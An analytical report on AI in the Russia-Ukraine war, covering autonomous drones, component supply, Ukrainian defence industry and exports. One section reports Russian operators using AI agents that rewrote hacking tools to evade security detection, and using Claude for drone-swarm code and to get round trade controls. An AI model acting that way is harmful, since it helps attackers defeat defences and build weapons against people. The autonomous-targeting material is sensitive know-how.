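The V2U, which Ukraine's military intelligence described in 2025, is the best evidence that Russia does more than copy. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, which could have given an operator some control. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communications, according to CSIS. They navigate by their own sensors and search for targets with an onboard computer. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

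The V2U may also work in groups. Six or seven fly in formation, and when air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and regroup. The drones may use cameras to recognise each other by markings on their wings, although CSIS says it inferred this from pictures and cannot confirm it.

In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. The CSIS report treats this as a decision the drones made as a group, but V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so a person might have redirected the seven. The later drones are much better evidence of autonomy because nobody could have chosen their targets in flight, though they don't show how well the software chooses targets.

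*How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, an August 2026 investigation by the Ukrainian news outlet Frontliner, traces Russia's progress year by year. In 2022 Russia used AI mostly to make fake text, photos and videos. In 2023 it claimed to have added AI to the Lancet attack drone, but the evidence came from promotional videos and Russian media. Frontliner dates the widespread use of target-recognition and terminal-guidance modules to 2024, and the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera and an AI module to 19 June 2025. In 2026 Russia presented the Geran-4, which reportedly finds and attacks targets on its own.

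Parts of this timeline seem to overstate Russia's progress. It dates the widespread use of AI modules to a year before the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had reached that point, although the institute defined AI more strictly. Frontliner also credits the V2U with coordinating dozens of drones, far more than the six or seven that CSIS describes.

Russia is also improving the AI in its long-range drones. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Gerans can now navigate using stored images of the terrain. According to ISW, the smaller Chernika-2 was already reported to have visual navigation in summer 2025.

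T2COM (2025), a US Army command, was less impressed in December 2025. It called Russia's deployment of AI-enabled weapons "varied, but insufficient" and found that Russia had mainly used AI on the battlefield to analyse data. This assessment is compatible with CSIS's findings if Russia has a few advanced drones and many ordinary ones. It also predates some of the most worrying reports. According to the pro-government Russian site Life.ru, Beskrestnov described at the end of June 2026 a Molniya that had attacked a Ukrainian target with only a camera and a computer on board and no control antenna. The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia came within a week.

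### How Russia scales up what works

The Molniya is a less sophisticated weapon than the V2U but probably a more important one. Civilian engineers and volunteers developed it in garages, working closely with troops at the front. After it proved useful, the state paid to expand production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge. Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, has said he is fully satisfied with this "garage-level" development, according to CSIS.

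Russia now fits basic terminal guidance to every mass-produced version of a drone that it launches thousands of times a month. The software follows a moving shape but cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. Ukrainian companies sell similar software, but most of Ukraine's short-range FPV drones probably still lack it.

The Molniya is also cheap. The first version reportedly cost about $300, while CSIS puts the Lancet, which does a similar job, at around $50,000. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets in September 2025. Even at $1,000 each, the Molniya-2s would have cost $2.2 million in total, compared with $20 million for the Lancets.

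Training followed a similar path from volunteers to the state. Project Archangel, which a Russian entrepreneur founded in 2022, grew into a network of drone schools in about 20 cities, with courses that typically last two to three months. In August 2024 the Defence Ministry set up Rubicon, which both fights and teaches. It absorbed experienced volunteer units and sends its operators to different parts of the front to set up local schools and pass on new tactics. In 2025 Russia created a separate branch for unmanned systems, with Rubicon as its leading formation.

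Rubicon's crews helped drive Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region in early 2025, and Ukrainian soldiers near Kostiantynivka called their later arrival there a "turning point", according to ISW. Rubicon also attacks the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone crews depend on, which can do more damage than hitting the drones one at a time. These attacks don't require a new algorithm. But Russia took about two years to get from the first volunteer schools to Rubicon, so even its most successful organisational change was slow by Kiro's standard.

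Russia's long-range drones benefit from competition between factories. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes parallel plants that run competing design programmes, buy commercial electronics from China and turn improvised modifications into standard parts. It presents Russia's speed in reconfiguring the drone as more remarkable than the technology.

Russia can also be very slow. Its troops relied on unauthorized Starlink terminals, and analysts had warned of the danger for years. When SpaceX cut off this access in February 2026, Russia's own satellite network could not cover the front line or handle drone video, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid*. The report attributes this to institutions that reward loyalty over competence and treat initiative as a threat. This seems at odds with the success of the Molniya, but an army that is good at adopting a proven drone may still be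 bad at preparing for problems that have not happened yet.

Large Russian companies have done no better than the satellite planners. Kronshtadt, once a flagship drone maker, has promoted AI-controlled swarms since 2021, but there is no public evidence that it has fielded one, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. In *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 14, 2026* (2026), ISW reports that Russia is now centralising drone purchases for its new branch, and expects this to have both good and bad consequences. Standard models are easier to supply, repair and teach, but a central office could also reject an early prototype from a small workshop that might have become the next Molniya.

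### Chips from abroad

Russia builds its AI drones with imported electronics. CSIS examined a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts from captured and destroyed weapons and found 705 drone components that could support AI. American companies made 69 per cent of the memory units, about 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the total.

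These figures seem to contradict ISW, which reports that Russian drone makers depend critically on Chinese parts. But CSIS counted only AI-related components and sorted them by where the manufacturer is headquartered, while ISW also included engines, antennas and control boards. American-designed chips can also reach Russia through China, which CSIS calls the main conduit. The CSIS sample includes only components that Ukraine recovered, and it counts every processor that could theoretically run AI, whether or not it did.

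Sanctions have evidently made these parts harder to buy without cutting off the supply. A drone needs only a small commercial chip, mass-produced for civilian products, which is much easier to smuggle than the equipment for a data centre. Russia's weakness in advanced AI also matters less because a network that recognises trucks does not have to be a leading model. Frontliner points out that Russia did not appear in Stanford University's 2024 count of notable AI models, in which the United States had 40 and China 15. For larger systems, Russian developers adapt freely available Western and Chinese models. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, also contrasts the country's struggling AI sector with the weapon it managed to field.

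Ukraine has no clear advantage here. Bondar told Nover in 2025 that chips and electronics were the only drone components Ukraine could not make itself, and that it bought whatever Chinese or American parts were cost-effective. Ukraine can buy American chips legally, which should make its supply cheaper and more reliable than Russia's, but the two countries often use much the same chips.

### AI agents and stolen software

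Russian developers and spies have also used Western AI models directly. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, describes three relevant cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). In one, a Russian espionage group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The group then spent several days working out the product's design and suppliers. AI agents carried out much of the operation, and when security programs detected the group's hacking tools, the agents rewrote the tools until they were no longer detected.

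The agents completed a full adaptation cycle with little human involvement. They detected a countermeasure, changed the code, tested it and prepared it for use again. They could do this because they didn't have to manufacture or transport anything or train soldiers, whereas a drone's software always depends on those stages to some extent.

In the second case, a small team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team trained a recognition model on Ukrainian combat footage that it had collected without permission. Anthropic believes they were freelancers, not a state body, and could not verify their claims of government funding. They tested the software in simulations and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards, but that is far from a working swarm at the front. In the third case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for ways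 around European trade controls. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to these activities.

*How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026), an article in the newsletter The Counteroffensive, introduces these findings by claiming that Russian operators are handing "their entire espionage and weapons workflows" to AI agents. This is nearly true of the espionage group, although people still set its targets and refined the agents' instructions. The claim overstates AI's role in the weapons work, where Anthropic describes a few people using AI to write and test code. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) is more careful and describes humans as overseers only in connection with cyberattacks.

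Anthropic sees only the misuse it detects of its own models, so nobody can tell from these cases how much of Russia's weapons software is now written by AI. The company also has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. But if a handful of freelancers could get this far with a commercial product, better-funded teams can presumably do more.

### Is Ukraine still ahead in software?

In March 2025, Bondar told Nover that Ukraine was "still more advanced" and led in software development, though she called it a constant race. She mainly credited Ukraine's engineers. Many had done outsourced work for American companies before the war, which gave the country a larger pool of talent, and more of them volunteered to help the army.

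AI agents weaken that argument. An army gains less from having twice as many good programmers when a few people can direct agents that write most of the code. Ukrainian developers can use the same tools and should have easier access to them. They might work faster than before and still have less of a lead over Russia.

Later assessments suggest a narrower gap. The Foreign Policy Research Institute concluded in April 2026 that Ukraine usually innovates first, while Russia copies the results and often scales them more effectively. It also found that Russia had narrowed the gap in drone use during 2025. Bondar did not withdraw her view of Ukraine's software in her April 2026 report. But she now thought Russia had probably deployed a "killer robot", a 	type of weapon she had said a year earlier was not on the battlefield.

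In September, Beskrestnov went further and said that Ukraine had fallen behind Russia in putting AI on board combat drones, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru, which relied on a Telegram channel. The Russian state broadcaster RT reported that he cited the V2U and a new Molniya as examples and said Ukraine was not yet using such technology on a large scale. Russian media have reason to publicise such an admission, and Beskrestnov, whose job is to warn about new threats, has reason to put it strongly. But the reported claim is consistent with his other warnings that summer and autumn, which Ukrainian outlets also reported.

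Beskrestnov's claim seems to conflict with Ukraine's heavy use of AI-guided Hornets, but he probably meant drones that work without an operator. Ukraine may well make more AI-guided strikes behind the front, while Russia is more willing to launch drones that nobody can contact.

That difference is partly a matter of choice. Bondar said in 2025 that Ukrainian developers could already combine navigation and target recognition in one drone, but the military did not trust the result. In one case the software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the episode persuaded the people involved to leave the final decision to humans. Russia, by contrast, has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. Russia's lead in autonomy may therefore come largely from a greater tolerance for mistakes rather than from better programmers.

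Ukraine's lead is probably safest in software that connects many units, such as Delta. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026) finds that Russia no longer prioritizes building one comprehensive command system and is moving towards the programs its troops need. Ukraine's best systems began in much the same way.

### How long can a lead in algorithms last?

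An improvement gives one side a lead until the enemy copies or counters it. Suppose Ukraine introduces a significant improvement every 12 weeks, and Russia needs eight weeks to match or counter each one. Ukraine is then ahead two-thirds of the time. If Russia cuts its response to four weeks, Ukraine is ahead only a third of the time, and would need a new improvement every six weeks to get back to two-thirds. Russia is also making improvements, so Ukraine would be catching up in some of those weeks.

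This is why retired US general David Petraeus argues that the advantage goes to the side that "learns and iterates fastest", in an article summarised in Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, April 13–20, 2026* (2026). *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) also describes a sustained contest in which both sides seek an advantage by innovating quickly.

Guidance software is unusually easy to copy. Engineers can study crashed drones, and spies can steal code. Often neither is necessary, because both sides start from public research, free models and similar chips, and seeing a drone hit its target through heavy jamming shows that the idea works. A study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian technology site AIN, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), points out that such software is also cheap and easy to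 transfer from one weapon to another. Matching camera images to a map is also an old technique, which American Tomahawk cruise missiles used in the 1980s.

The two sides may also reach the same solution without copying each other, since they face the same jamming and have the same parts. In the August 2026 essay *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, Shekhovtsov argues that Russia and Ukraine developed two major answers to jamming at the same time, although neither had invented the underlying technology. The Institute for the Study of War likewise found that both had been increasing their work on machine vision since at least mid-2023.

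Some advantages are harder to copy than code. Russia would need a long time to reproduce the habits, contacts and shared data that let a Ukrainian crew report a problem in the morning and speak to a developer in the afternoon. Ukraine can't copy Russia's factories or Rubicon's instructors the way it could copy software. A lead can also last longer if the enemy doesn't know why its countermeasure failed, or if responding requires new equipment, as with Ukraine's analogue detectors.

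The summer of 2025 is a useful precedent. ISW judged in August that Russia had a technological advantage at the front because of its longer-range, jam-resistant drones and the way it combined them. Drones had extended the most dangerous zone from at most 2 kilometres in 2024 to at least 10, and some Ukrainian soldiers were walking up to 14 kilometres to deliver supplies. But ISW thought the advantage could "likely be made fleeting" if Ukraine found countermeasures. Russia did not achieve a breakthrough that autumn, and by the following summer Ukraine was using Hornets to attack Russian supply roads in much the same way. Russia has begun to respond with nets, painted trucks and men armed with shotguns.

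## Is Ukraine a world centre for autonomous combat systems?

Ukraine is probably the best place in the world to test whether an AI-guided drone works, and few countries make cheap drones in such quantities. But it is well behind the leaders in investment, exports, original research and control of key components. Kiro's description is fair if a "centre" is a place where people test and use these weapons, but premature if it means a place the rest of the world buys them from. The second kind of centre would last longer, because an enemy can copy guidance software within months, while companies and foreign customers can outlast any one algorithm.

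### Combat use, companies and components

Ukraine's strongest claim to being a world centre is its combat use of these systems. Its forces used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months. Only Russia has comparable experience of flying AI-guided drones against an army trying to stop them. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that Ukraine is "the place where you can understand whether your system works". But most of these weapons are only partly autonomous.

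Ukraine also looks strong by number of companies. According to OSW, 41 new companies registered as aircraft makers in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025, for a total of 463. Drones account for nearly all of the growth. But registering a company is cheap, and some of these may never have delivered a drone. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Ranks Fifth in Europe for Defense Startup Founders* (2026) counts only 82 Ukrainian founders, presumably because the ranking leaves out most small workshops.

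Ukraine has less claim to have invented the technology. In the 1990s, Israel Aerospace Industries was already selling the Harpy, a drone that searches for radar signals and dives at their source without an operator. Ukrainian guidance software draws heavily on public research, free models and foreign chips. Ukrainian engineers have, however, made such technology work on a heavily jammed front for around $100 a drone. They have also built Delta, which Germany now wants for its own army.

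China is the centre if the test is control of components. OSW found that 98 per cent of the drones weighing up to 7 kilograms that Ukraine imported in 2024 came from China, nearly 600,000 of them. The Chinese share was about 32 per cent for drones between 7 and 25 kilograms and 9.5 per cent for heavier ones. OSW doubted that a Chinese embargo on Ukraine alone would do much damage, because most of the goods arrive through third countries. For example, Poland's drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. A Chinese embargo on all of Europe would be far more serious, though OSW thought it unlikely.

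### Brave1 and private investment

Brave1 is the state's main tool for turning workshops into suppliers. It gives grants, organises tests, introduces developers to soldiers and investors, and runs an online market where military units order equipment. Since 2023 it has awarded more than 1,000 grants totalling 6.2 billion hryvnias, roughly $145 million, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн* ("Brave1 has already funded Ukrainian defence developments worth 6.2 billion hryvnias", 2026). The averages in the table are calculated from the magazine's totals.

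| Programme | Grants | Total, hryvnias | Average, hryvnias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main programme | 977 | 2.3 billion | 2.4 million |
| Missiles and AI | 20 | 145 million | 7.3 million |
| Contests for products with set specifications | 34 | 3.7 billion | 109 million |
| EU-backed programme for interceptors and radars | 11 | 81 million | 7.4 million |

The 34 contest projects received about 60 per cent of the money. Those contests covered autonomy, but also cruise and ballistic missiles, air defence systems and explosives production. There is no public breakdown, so autonomy may have received a large part of the 3.7 billion or very little. The only programme with AI in its description accounts for 2 per cent of the total, and it also funds missiles. In the main programme, 215 grants went to aerial drones, 199 to ground robots and 49 to electronic warfare and signals intelligence. Some of those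 products surely contain AI, but the ground robots could include remote-controlled vehicles that don't use it.

Kiro's figure of "hundreds of defence-tech and AI projects" is therefore correct for defence projects and perhaps too low. The number of AI projects depends on what one counts. The 46 AI products that the ministry listed on its online market in September 2026 are a better guide to what troops can order.

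UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Built Its Defense Tech Ecosystem on Trust, And It’s Paying Off*, an opinion piece on a state-backed site, argues that few countries could replicate the way Brave1 connects soldiers, engineers, officials and investors. That may be true. A typical grant of about $55,000 is small by the standards of American start-ups, but the recipient also gets access to people who will use the product in combat and report its faults the same week. A fair evaluation of Brave1 would need to establish how many of the products it funded reached the front in quantity and how many would have got there without the grant, neither of which can be judged from the number of grants.

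Brave1 also seeks private investment, but Ukrainian defence start-ups raise little by international standards. In December 2025 Компьютерное Обозрение reported that about 50 of them had raised just over $105 million in a year, or around $2 million each. Himera, which makes secure radios, raised $2.5 million that month. By comparison, the German company Helsing, which develops AI for weapons, announced a single funding round of €600 million in June 2025. Anduril, an American company that also develops AI for weapons, announced one of $2.5 billion, about 24 times the Ukrainian start-ups' total.

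The comparison is somewhat unfair to Ukraine, where engineers cost less and many companies fund their growth with sales to the army instead of venture capital. Investment is also rising from a very low base. 24 Канал's *З 50 тисяч доларів до мільйонів* (2026) ("From $50,000 to millions") describes how much foreign investors have increased their stakes since 2022. Yellow Blue's *The Ukrainian defense industry is developing*, a guide for investors, reports rounds of several million euros. In November 2026 Brave1 opened an online platform where companies can look for private investors, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Українські defense-tech компанії отримали платформу для пошуку інвесторів* (2026) ("Ukrainian defence-tech companies get a platform for finding investors").

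Even so, the business site Delo.ua traced the industry's path from volunteers' donations to the Nasdaq stock exchange and concluded that private capital would not replace state orders. Investors can pay for prototypes and factories, but only an army can buy drones in very large numbers.

### The state as the main customer

The drone sector quickly became profitable after losing more than 2 billion hryvnias in 2022. According to OSW, it earned a net profit of over 4.6 billion in 2023 on revenues of more than 44 billion, and over 13.8 billion in 2024 on revenues of up to 100 billion (about $2.5 billion at the 2024 exchange rate), a profit margin of 14 per cent. OSW also reports that Ukrainian manufacturers sold drones and other aircraft worth 42.9 billion hryvnias in 2024, less than half of the revenue figure. Resold imports and sales between companies may explain part of the difference.

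The sector is now much larger. Ukraine contracted for about $8 billion worth of drones in the first half of 2026, more than three times the sector's revenue for the whole of 2024. The contracts may overstate the sector's revenue, because companies may deliver late and some of the money may go to foreign manufacturers such as the maker of the Hornet. But even if a third of the money went to foreign manufacturers, Ukrainian companies would have won orders worth twice their 2024 revenue in six months.

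Much of this money comes from abroad. The EU's loan was decisive in increasing the drone supply in 2026, and Ukraine is counting on it again for 2027, when it plans to double deliveries, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Україна планує подвоїти випуск дронів у 2027 році* (2026) ("Ukraine plans to double drone output in 2027"). Drones would then make up more than half of all the weapons the armed forces need. An industry that sells mainly to one government, which borrows from its allies, can grow or shrink very quickly.

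The state's drone purchasing has drawn a lot of criticism. OSW reports that Ukraine signed contracts for 1.6 million drones in 2024, worth 114 billion hryvnias, but placed only 15.4 billion of that through open tenders and the rest in secret. Secrecy makes it harder for Russia to find factories, but it also makes inflated prices harder to notice, and investigators have opened corruption cases over drone purchases. New rules in December 2024 required certificates and expert assessments for each model. They addressed a real problem, since the drone forces were using more than 250 models, but they slowed purchases and gave officials another opportunity to demand bribes.

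Companies also complain about the state's profit cap, which since 2023 has allowed drone makers a profit of at most 25 per cent of production costs. TAF Industries told the Kyiv Independent that this limits how much it can reinvest in new technology (Laichter, 2026, *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper*). The rule probably favours assembling proven drones over risky research, because a company that spends two years on a guidance system that fails has no production costs to add a profit to.

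### What do the foreign companies do in Ukraine?

Censor.NET's summary names Palantir, Rheinmetall, Baykar and Shield AI as "partners and investors". All four have worked with Ukraine, but only two of them have focused mainly on AI in that work.

Palantir's work clearly concerns AI, and Ukraine has used its software for years, most visibly to plan long-range strikes. According to The Insider, a small team of local specialists in Kyiv adapts the software to conditions at the front. The Economy Ministry also uses it to decide which areas to demine first, and the Education Ministry uses it to assess school safety. The Insider describes Palantir as a supplier that gains its largest testing ground for military AI. It mentions no stakes in Ukrainian companies, so "partner" fits better than "investor".

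Rheinmetall's best-known Ukrainian projects are traditional. In 2023 it set up a joint venture with Ukraine's state arms group to repair armoured vehicles, and it opened a workshop the following year. It also agreed to build an artillery shell factory, which had fallen behind schedule by the second half of 2025. Rheinmetall has supplied automated surveillance systems that combine camera towers with small drones, but its main contribution has been vehicles, guns and ammunition, so it would be a poor example to support the claim that algorithms are replacing hardware.

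Baykar, the Turkish maker of the Bayraktar TB2 drone, began building a factory near Kyiv in February 2024 and expected to finish in about a year. Russian missiles hit the site in August 2025. Baykar's large Akinci drone can fly on Ukrainian engines. This is one of the few cases in which a leading foreign drone maker depends on a key Ukrainian component, though engines are not autonomy technology.

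Shield AI fits Kiro's argument best. Its main product is software that flies aircraft without a pilot or satellite navigation, and it has an office in Kyiv. Ukrainian forces have flown its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in combat since 2024. Shield AI and the Ukrainian company Iron Belly have also tested American software with a Ukrainian weapon. This is joint development, but a weapon needs much more than one test before it enters regular service.

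The most important omission is Eric Schmidt's company, Perennial Autonomy. In July 2025, Ukraine announced a partnership with the company that was meant to supply hundreds of thousands of drones that year. The public record does not show whether the company came close to that number. But its Hornet is the AI-guided strike drone with the best evidence of large-scale use, and its Merops interceptor is also in service. The Insider describes the company's approach as combining software with mass production instead of perfecting individual weapons, which is also roughly what Kiro thinks Ukraine does well.

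The claim about Ukraine's own industry is harder to support because the leading example of an AI weapon that Ukraine uses in large numbers belongs to an American billionaire. Ukraine provides data and its soldiers' combat experience, but the weapon's owners can sell an improved version to any buyer the US government approves.

Ukraine may gain more from joint production with governments. *In his first speech at NATO Parliamentary Assembly* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine had 11 joint arms projects with allies in November 2026 and planned to expand them in 2027. Under one agreement from that month, Britain will help build Ukrainian medium- and long-range strike drones on British territory for Ukraine's forces, according to Ukrinform's *Українські дрони middle strike та deep strike вироблятимуть у Британії* (2026) ("Ukrainian middle-strike and deep-strike drones to be made in Britain").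 This is the reverse of Baykar's plan to build a foreign design in a Ukrainian factory.

Factories in Britain are much safer from Russian missiles, but the jobs and some of the manufacturing skill will be British. The defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, described the bargain to EU ministers as Ukraine contributing expertise, quick adaptation and an understanding of the front, while Europe contributes "industrial base, technologies and scaling". Notably, he listed technologies as a European contribution.

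### The A1 centre and Fedorov's departure

The Defence Ministry founded the Defense AI Center A1 in March 2026 to turn combat data into usable tools. The Insider lists the centre's main tasks as analysing that data, forecasting what the enemy will do, developing autonomous systems and creating new tools for command. Tsvok told Hunder that the goal is a single operating system that recommends decisions at every level, from frontline units to strategic command. The ministry was also working on AI for recruitment and personnel.

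This is an enormous programme for a new office. Delta began with a much narrower task, and the state froze the more ambitious Dzvin. A1 can build on Delta's data and several years of experience. Its creation confirms that the state takes AI seriously, but it is less than a year old, and its plans are much easier to find than its results.

The centre also lost its main political sponsor after four months, when Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed Mykhailo Fedorov as defence minister on 15 July 2026 in a wider change of government. Fedorov had been in the job for six months. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Fedorov out as Ukraine’s defense minister in major government shake-up*, the president gave no public explanation at first. A Kyiv analyst spoke of alleged friction between Fedorov and the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, and of resistance to Fedorov's plans to reform the ministry. Dubenko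 (2026), in *Zelensky’s Fedorov Ouster Raises Questions Amid 40-Day Campaign*, also describes a conflict over strategy, loyalty and control of the wartime system.

Many Ukrainians were furious at Fedorov's dismissal. Eckel's *'What A Nightmare'* explains that many of them saw him as a break with old-fashioned military thinking and shady business interests. Orlova's *Former SBU Special Forces Chief Takes Over Ukraine’s Defense Ministry* (2026) reports that protests were still going on when Khmara took over as acting minister on 20 July. Fedorov turned down a job offer from Palantir's Alex Karp, according to NPR's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026). The Insider adds that Italy's defence minister offered him an adviser's post, but he chose to stay in Ukraine and work on military technology.

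Khmara commanded the special forces of Ukraine's security service and oversaw its long-range operations, and RFE/RL's *Zelenskyy's New Defense Chief Has Combat Kudos, But Faces Tough Political Challenge* describes him as steeped in drone technology. The AI programmes have largely continued. After Fedorov left, Avengers Labs opened to companies and allies, the large test of guided drones took place, and Khmara signed the AI agreement with Denmark, Ukrinform reported.

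Fedorov's other reforms may have suffered more. In his farewell message he listed 22 achievements and three unfinished tasks, one of which was to complete the move to buying weapons through tenders. That would have answered much of the criticism of state procurement. His adviser Serhii Sternenko, who had worked on supplying the army with drones, left with him and said improvements would now be harder to make.

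The new minister also talks more about hardware, at least in public. Mukhina (2026) reports in *"We need asymmetric effect," Defense Minister Khmara says* that in October Brave1 was opening grant contests for Ukrainian air-to-air missiles and radars, with jet engines to follow. At NATO's Parliamentary Assembly, Ukraine asked for 40 more fighter jets. This emphasis on hardware may reflect the audience more than his priorities, since allies have jets and Patriot missiles to give but little combat-tested AI. Still, the number of hardware requests casts some doubt on the claim that the government believes in a war of algorithms.

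### The shortage of specialists

Kiro's one reservation is that Ukraine lacks specialists in military AI, robotics and autonomous systems. Censor.NET's summary gives no figures, and the shortage is hard to measure, but there are good reasons to believe it exists. The ministry counts more than 200 companies that make AI drones. If each wanted only five people who can train and test a recognition model, together they would need over 1,000. The companies compete for these specialists with one another, with the state's own teams, with foreign companies that have offices in Kyiv, and with foreign employers who hire Ukrainians remotely and can pay more.

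The war has also reduced the supply of engineers. Since 2024 the army has been able to mobilise men from the age of 25, down from 27. Companies that the state considers critical can protect their staff from mobilisation, but a start-up that has not yet won a contract may struggle to qualify. Millions of Ukrainians have left the country. In August 2025 the government allowed men aged 18 to 22 to travel abroad. Future engineers are usually at university at that age.

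Some of the missing specialists are probably in the army already. Programmers' skills are probably wasted in an infantry trench, but not necessarily in a drone unit, because soldiers who can write code have built some of Ukraine's best tools. If the ministry's new personnel software can match recruits' skills to the right jobs, it might do more for military AI than another grant programme.

Shared platforms and AI coding agents also ease the shortage. A company that uses Avengers Labs, for example, does not need its own team to collect and label video. Both help robotics less, because someone still has to work out why a camera shakes loose at full throttle or why a ground robot gets stuck in mud. This work takes hardware experience, which is harder to acquire quickly.

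Peace could ease or worsen the shortage. Demobilisation would return engineers to companies, but the end of martial law would presumably let men of all ages leave the country, and many have families abroad. Engineers who stayed because of the war or the closed border might well take jobs in other countries. If many do, Ukraine will lose the skill that supposedly gives it a lasting advantage.

### Can Ukraine sell its combat experience?

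Kiro's forecast of a global advantage after the war depends on exports, because Ukraine's own army will buy much less. In the first half of 2026, Ukraine contracted for drones at a rate of about $16 billion a year. If peace cut that by three-quarters, the industry would need $12 billion in annual exports to stay the same size. Israel, one of the world's largest arms exporters, reported a record $14.8 billion in exports of all types of weapons in 2024. Ukraine's industry could shrink a great deal and still be a leading one, but keeping its present size without the war would take extraordinary sales abroad.

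For now the state makes such sales difficult. An export application needs approval from the defence and foreign ministries, two intelligence services and the security service, and then from a commission under the National Security and Defence Council. That commission resumed work only in February 2026 after a long break, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026) ("What is happening with Drone Deal and when the fast track will start working"). The commission stopped again for just over a month in the summer because the council's leadership changed.

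On 1 July the government introduced a faster procedure for partner countries to buy weapons. Euronews' *Ukraine launches 'transparent mechanism' allowing partner countries to buy weapons, Kyiv says* (2026) covered the launch, and officials presented the procedure to manufacturers the next day, according to РНБО's *Drone Deal*, an announcement by the Security and Defence Council. If every agency agrees and the product is not on a list of critical weapons, the export control service can issue a permit without the commission. Three months later, the service had issued no permits under the procedure. Laichter explains that the government had not finished the lists of critical weapons and eligible countries, so companies did not know what they could sell or to whom.

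The same resolution imposes a charge of 20 per cent on exports of finished products and 30 per cent on components. Under the domestic profit rule, a drone that costs $400 to make can sell to the Ukrainian state for at most $500. If the export charge applies to the sale price, a company selling the drone abroad for $500 would owe $100, its entire profit. Component makers would fare worse. Anastasiia Mishkina of the industry association Tech Force in UA gave the example of a Ukrainian sensor that costs $120 to produce and competes with a Chinese one priced at $150. If the Ukrainian maker matched that price, it would keep $105 after the charge and lose $15 on every sensor. It would have to charge over $171 to break even.

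The charge matters much less when foreign buyers pay Western prices. In June 2026 a Ukrainian unit bought 55 FPV drones for about $513 each, while the Pentagon set a price of $4,500 for a drone with similar key specifications. After a 20 per cent charge, a Ukrainian exporter would still receive $3,600, seven times the domestic price. Replacing Chinese parts, which the Pentagon restricts, would use up some of that difference but still leave plenty of room for profit.

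The ordinary procedure works better than the fast one. Ukrinform reported that by October 2026 the commission had processed more than 400 applications since February and approved over 90 per cent of them. Only 18 companies had permission to sell finished weapons, so most of the approvals presumably covered other items, such as components or technology. In August LB.ua published the industry's proposals for fixing the new resolution, and officials have since invited the associations to help amend it.

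There is a reasonable case for caution about exports. Syrskyi said in September that supplies had covered only 15–20 per cent of the armed forces' needs in the first half of the year, according to a headline on LB.ua. Exporting drones is hard to justify to a brigade that doesn't have enough of them, and an exported guidance system could end up in Russian hands. The companies reply that they can produce more than Kyiv can afford to buy, and that export income would help them expand. Both sides can be right, because the shortage is largely due to a lack of money. The best answer may be to export what the army has declined to buy, which is roughly what a list of critical weapons would allow if the government finished it.

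Ukrainian weapons have begun to sell on their merits. In February 2026 the F10, a strike drone made by Ukraine's F-Drones, came sixth among 25 entrants in a US military competition at Fort Benning and won a contract for 2,000 drones. The Ukrainian site vlasti.net, citing the monitoring project DeepState, said the export permit was the first known for finished combat drones for the US military. At about $4,500 each, the order would be worth $9 million, which is tiny compared with Ukraine's own purchases. The result is also a warning, because five competitors outscored a drone from the country with the most combat experience.

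Buyers elsewhere have more urgent reasons to be interested. Adamowski (2026), in *Ukraine could lift arms-exports ban this year as would-be buyers line up*, expected Gulf states under threat from Iran to be among the first large customers for Ukrainian air defence technology. Ukrainian interceptors were built to destroy Shaheds, the same drones these states face, so they need little adaptation. According to The Insider, Karp considers battlefield management systems Ukraine's main technological asset and a unique export product. Software like Delta also doesn't depend on Chinese motors or on factories that Russia can bomb.

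Baykar is an encouraging precedent for Ukraine because it shows that a combat reputation can sell weapons long after the original advantage has gone. Its TB2 drone became famous in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and the first weeks of the full-scale war in Ukraine, and more than 30 countries have ordered it. Russian air defences soon made it much less useful over the front, but orders continued because most buyers did not expect to fight Russia. In 2024 Baykar reported $1.8 billion in exports, while Ukraine's entire drone sector had revenues of about $2.5 billion, nearly all from the Ukrainian government and donors. But Baykar was free to export throughout and could quote customers a price and delivery date, whereas most Ukrainian companies still have to ask for permission first.

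## Who decides when an AI-guided weapon attacks?

In most attacks by AI-guided drones in this war, a person still chooses the target. There are exceptions on both sides, including a Russian attack that killed three civilians in July 2026. Censor.NET's summary of Kiro's column does not address what people still decide if algorithms decide battles. So far, people have kept the larger decisions, such as where a drone goes and what kinds of object it may attack, but they sometimes hand over the final decision to hit a particular truck or building.

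### Choosing a target and stopping an attack

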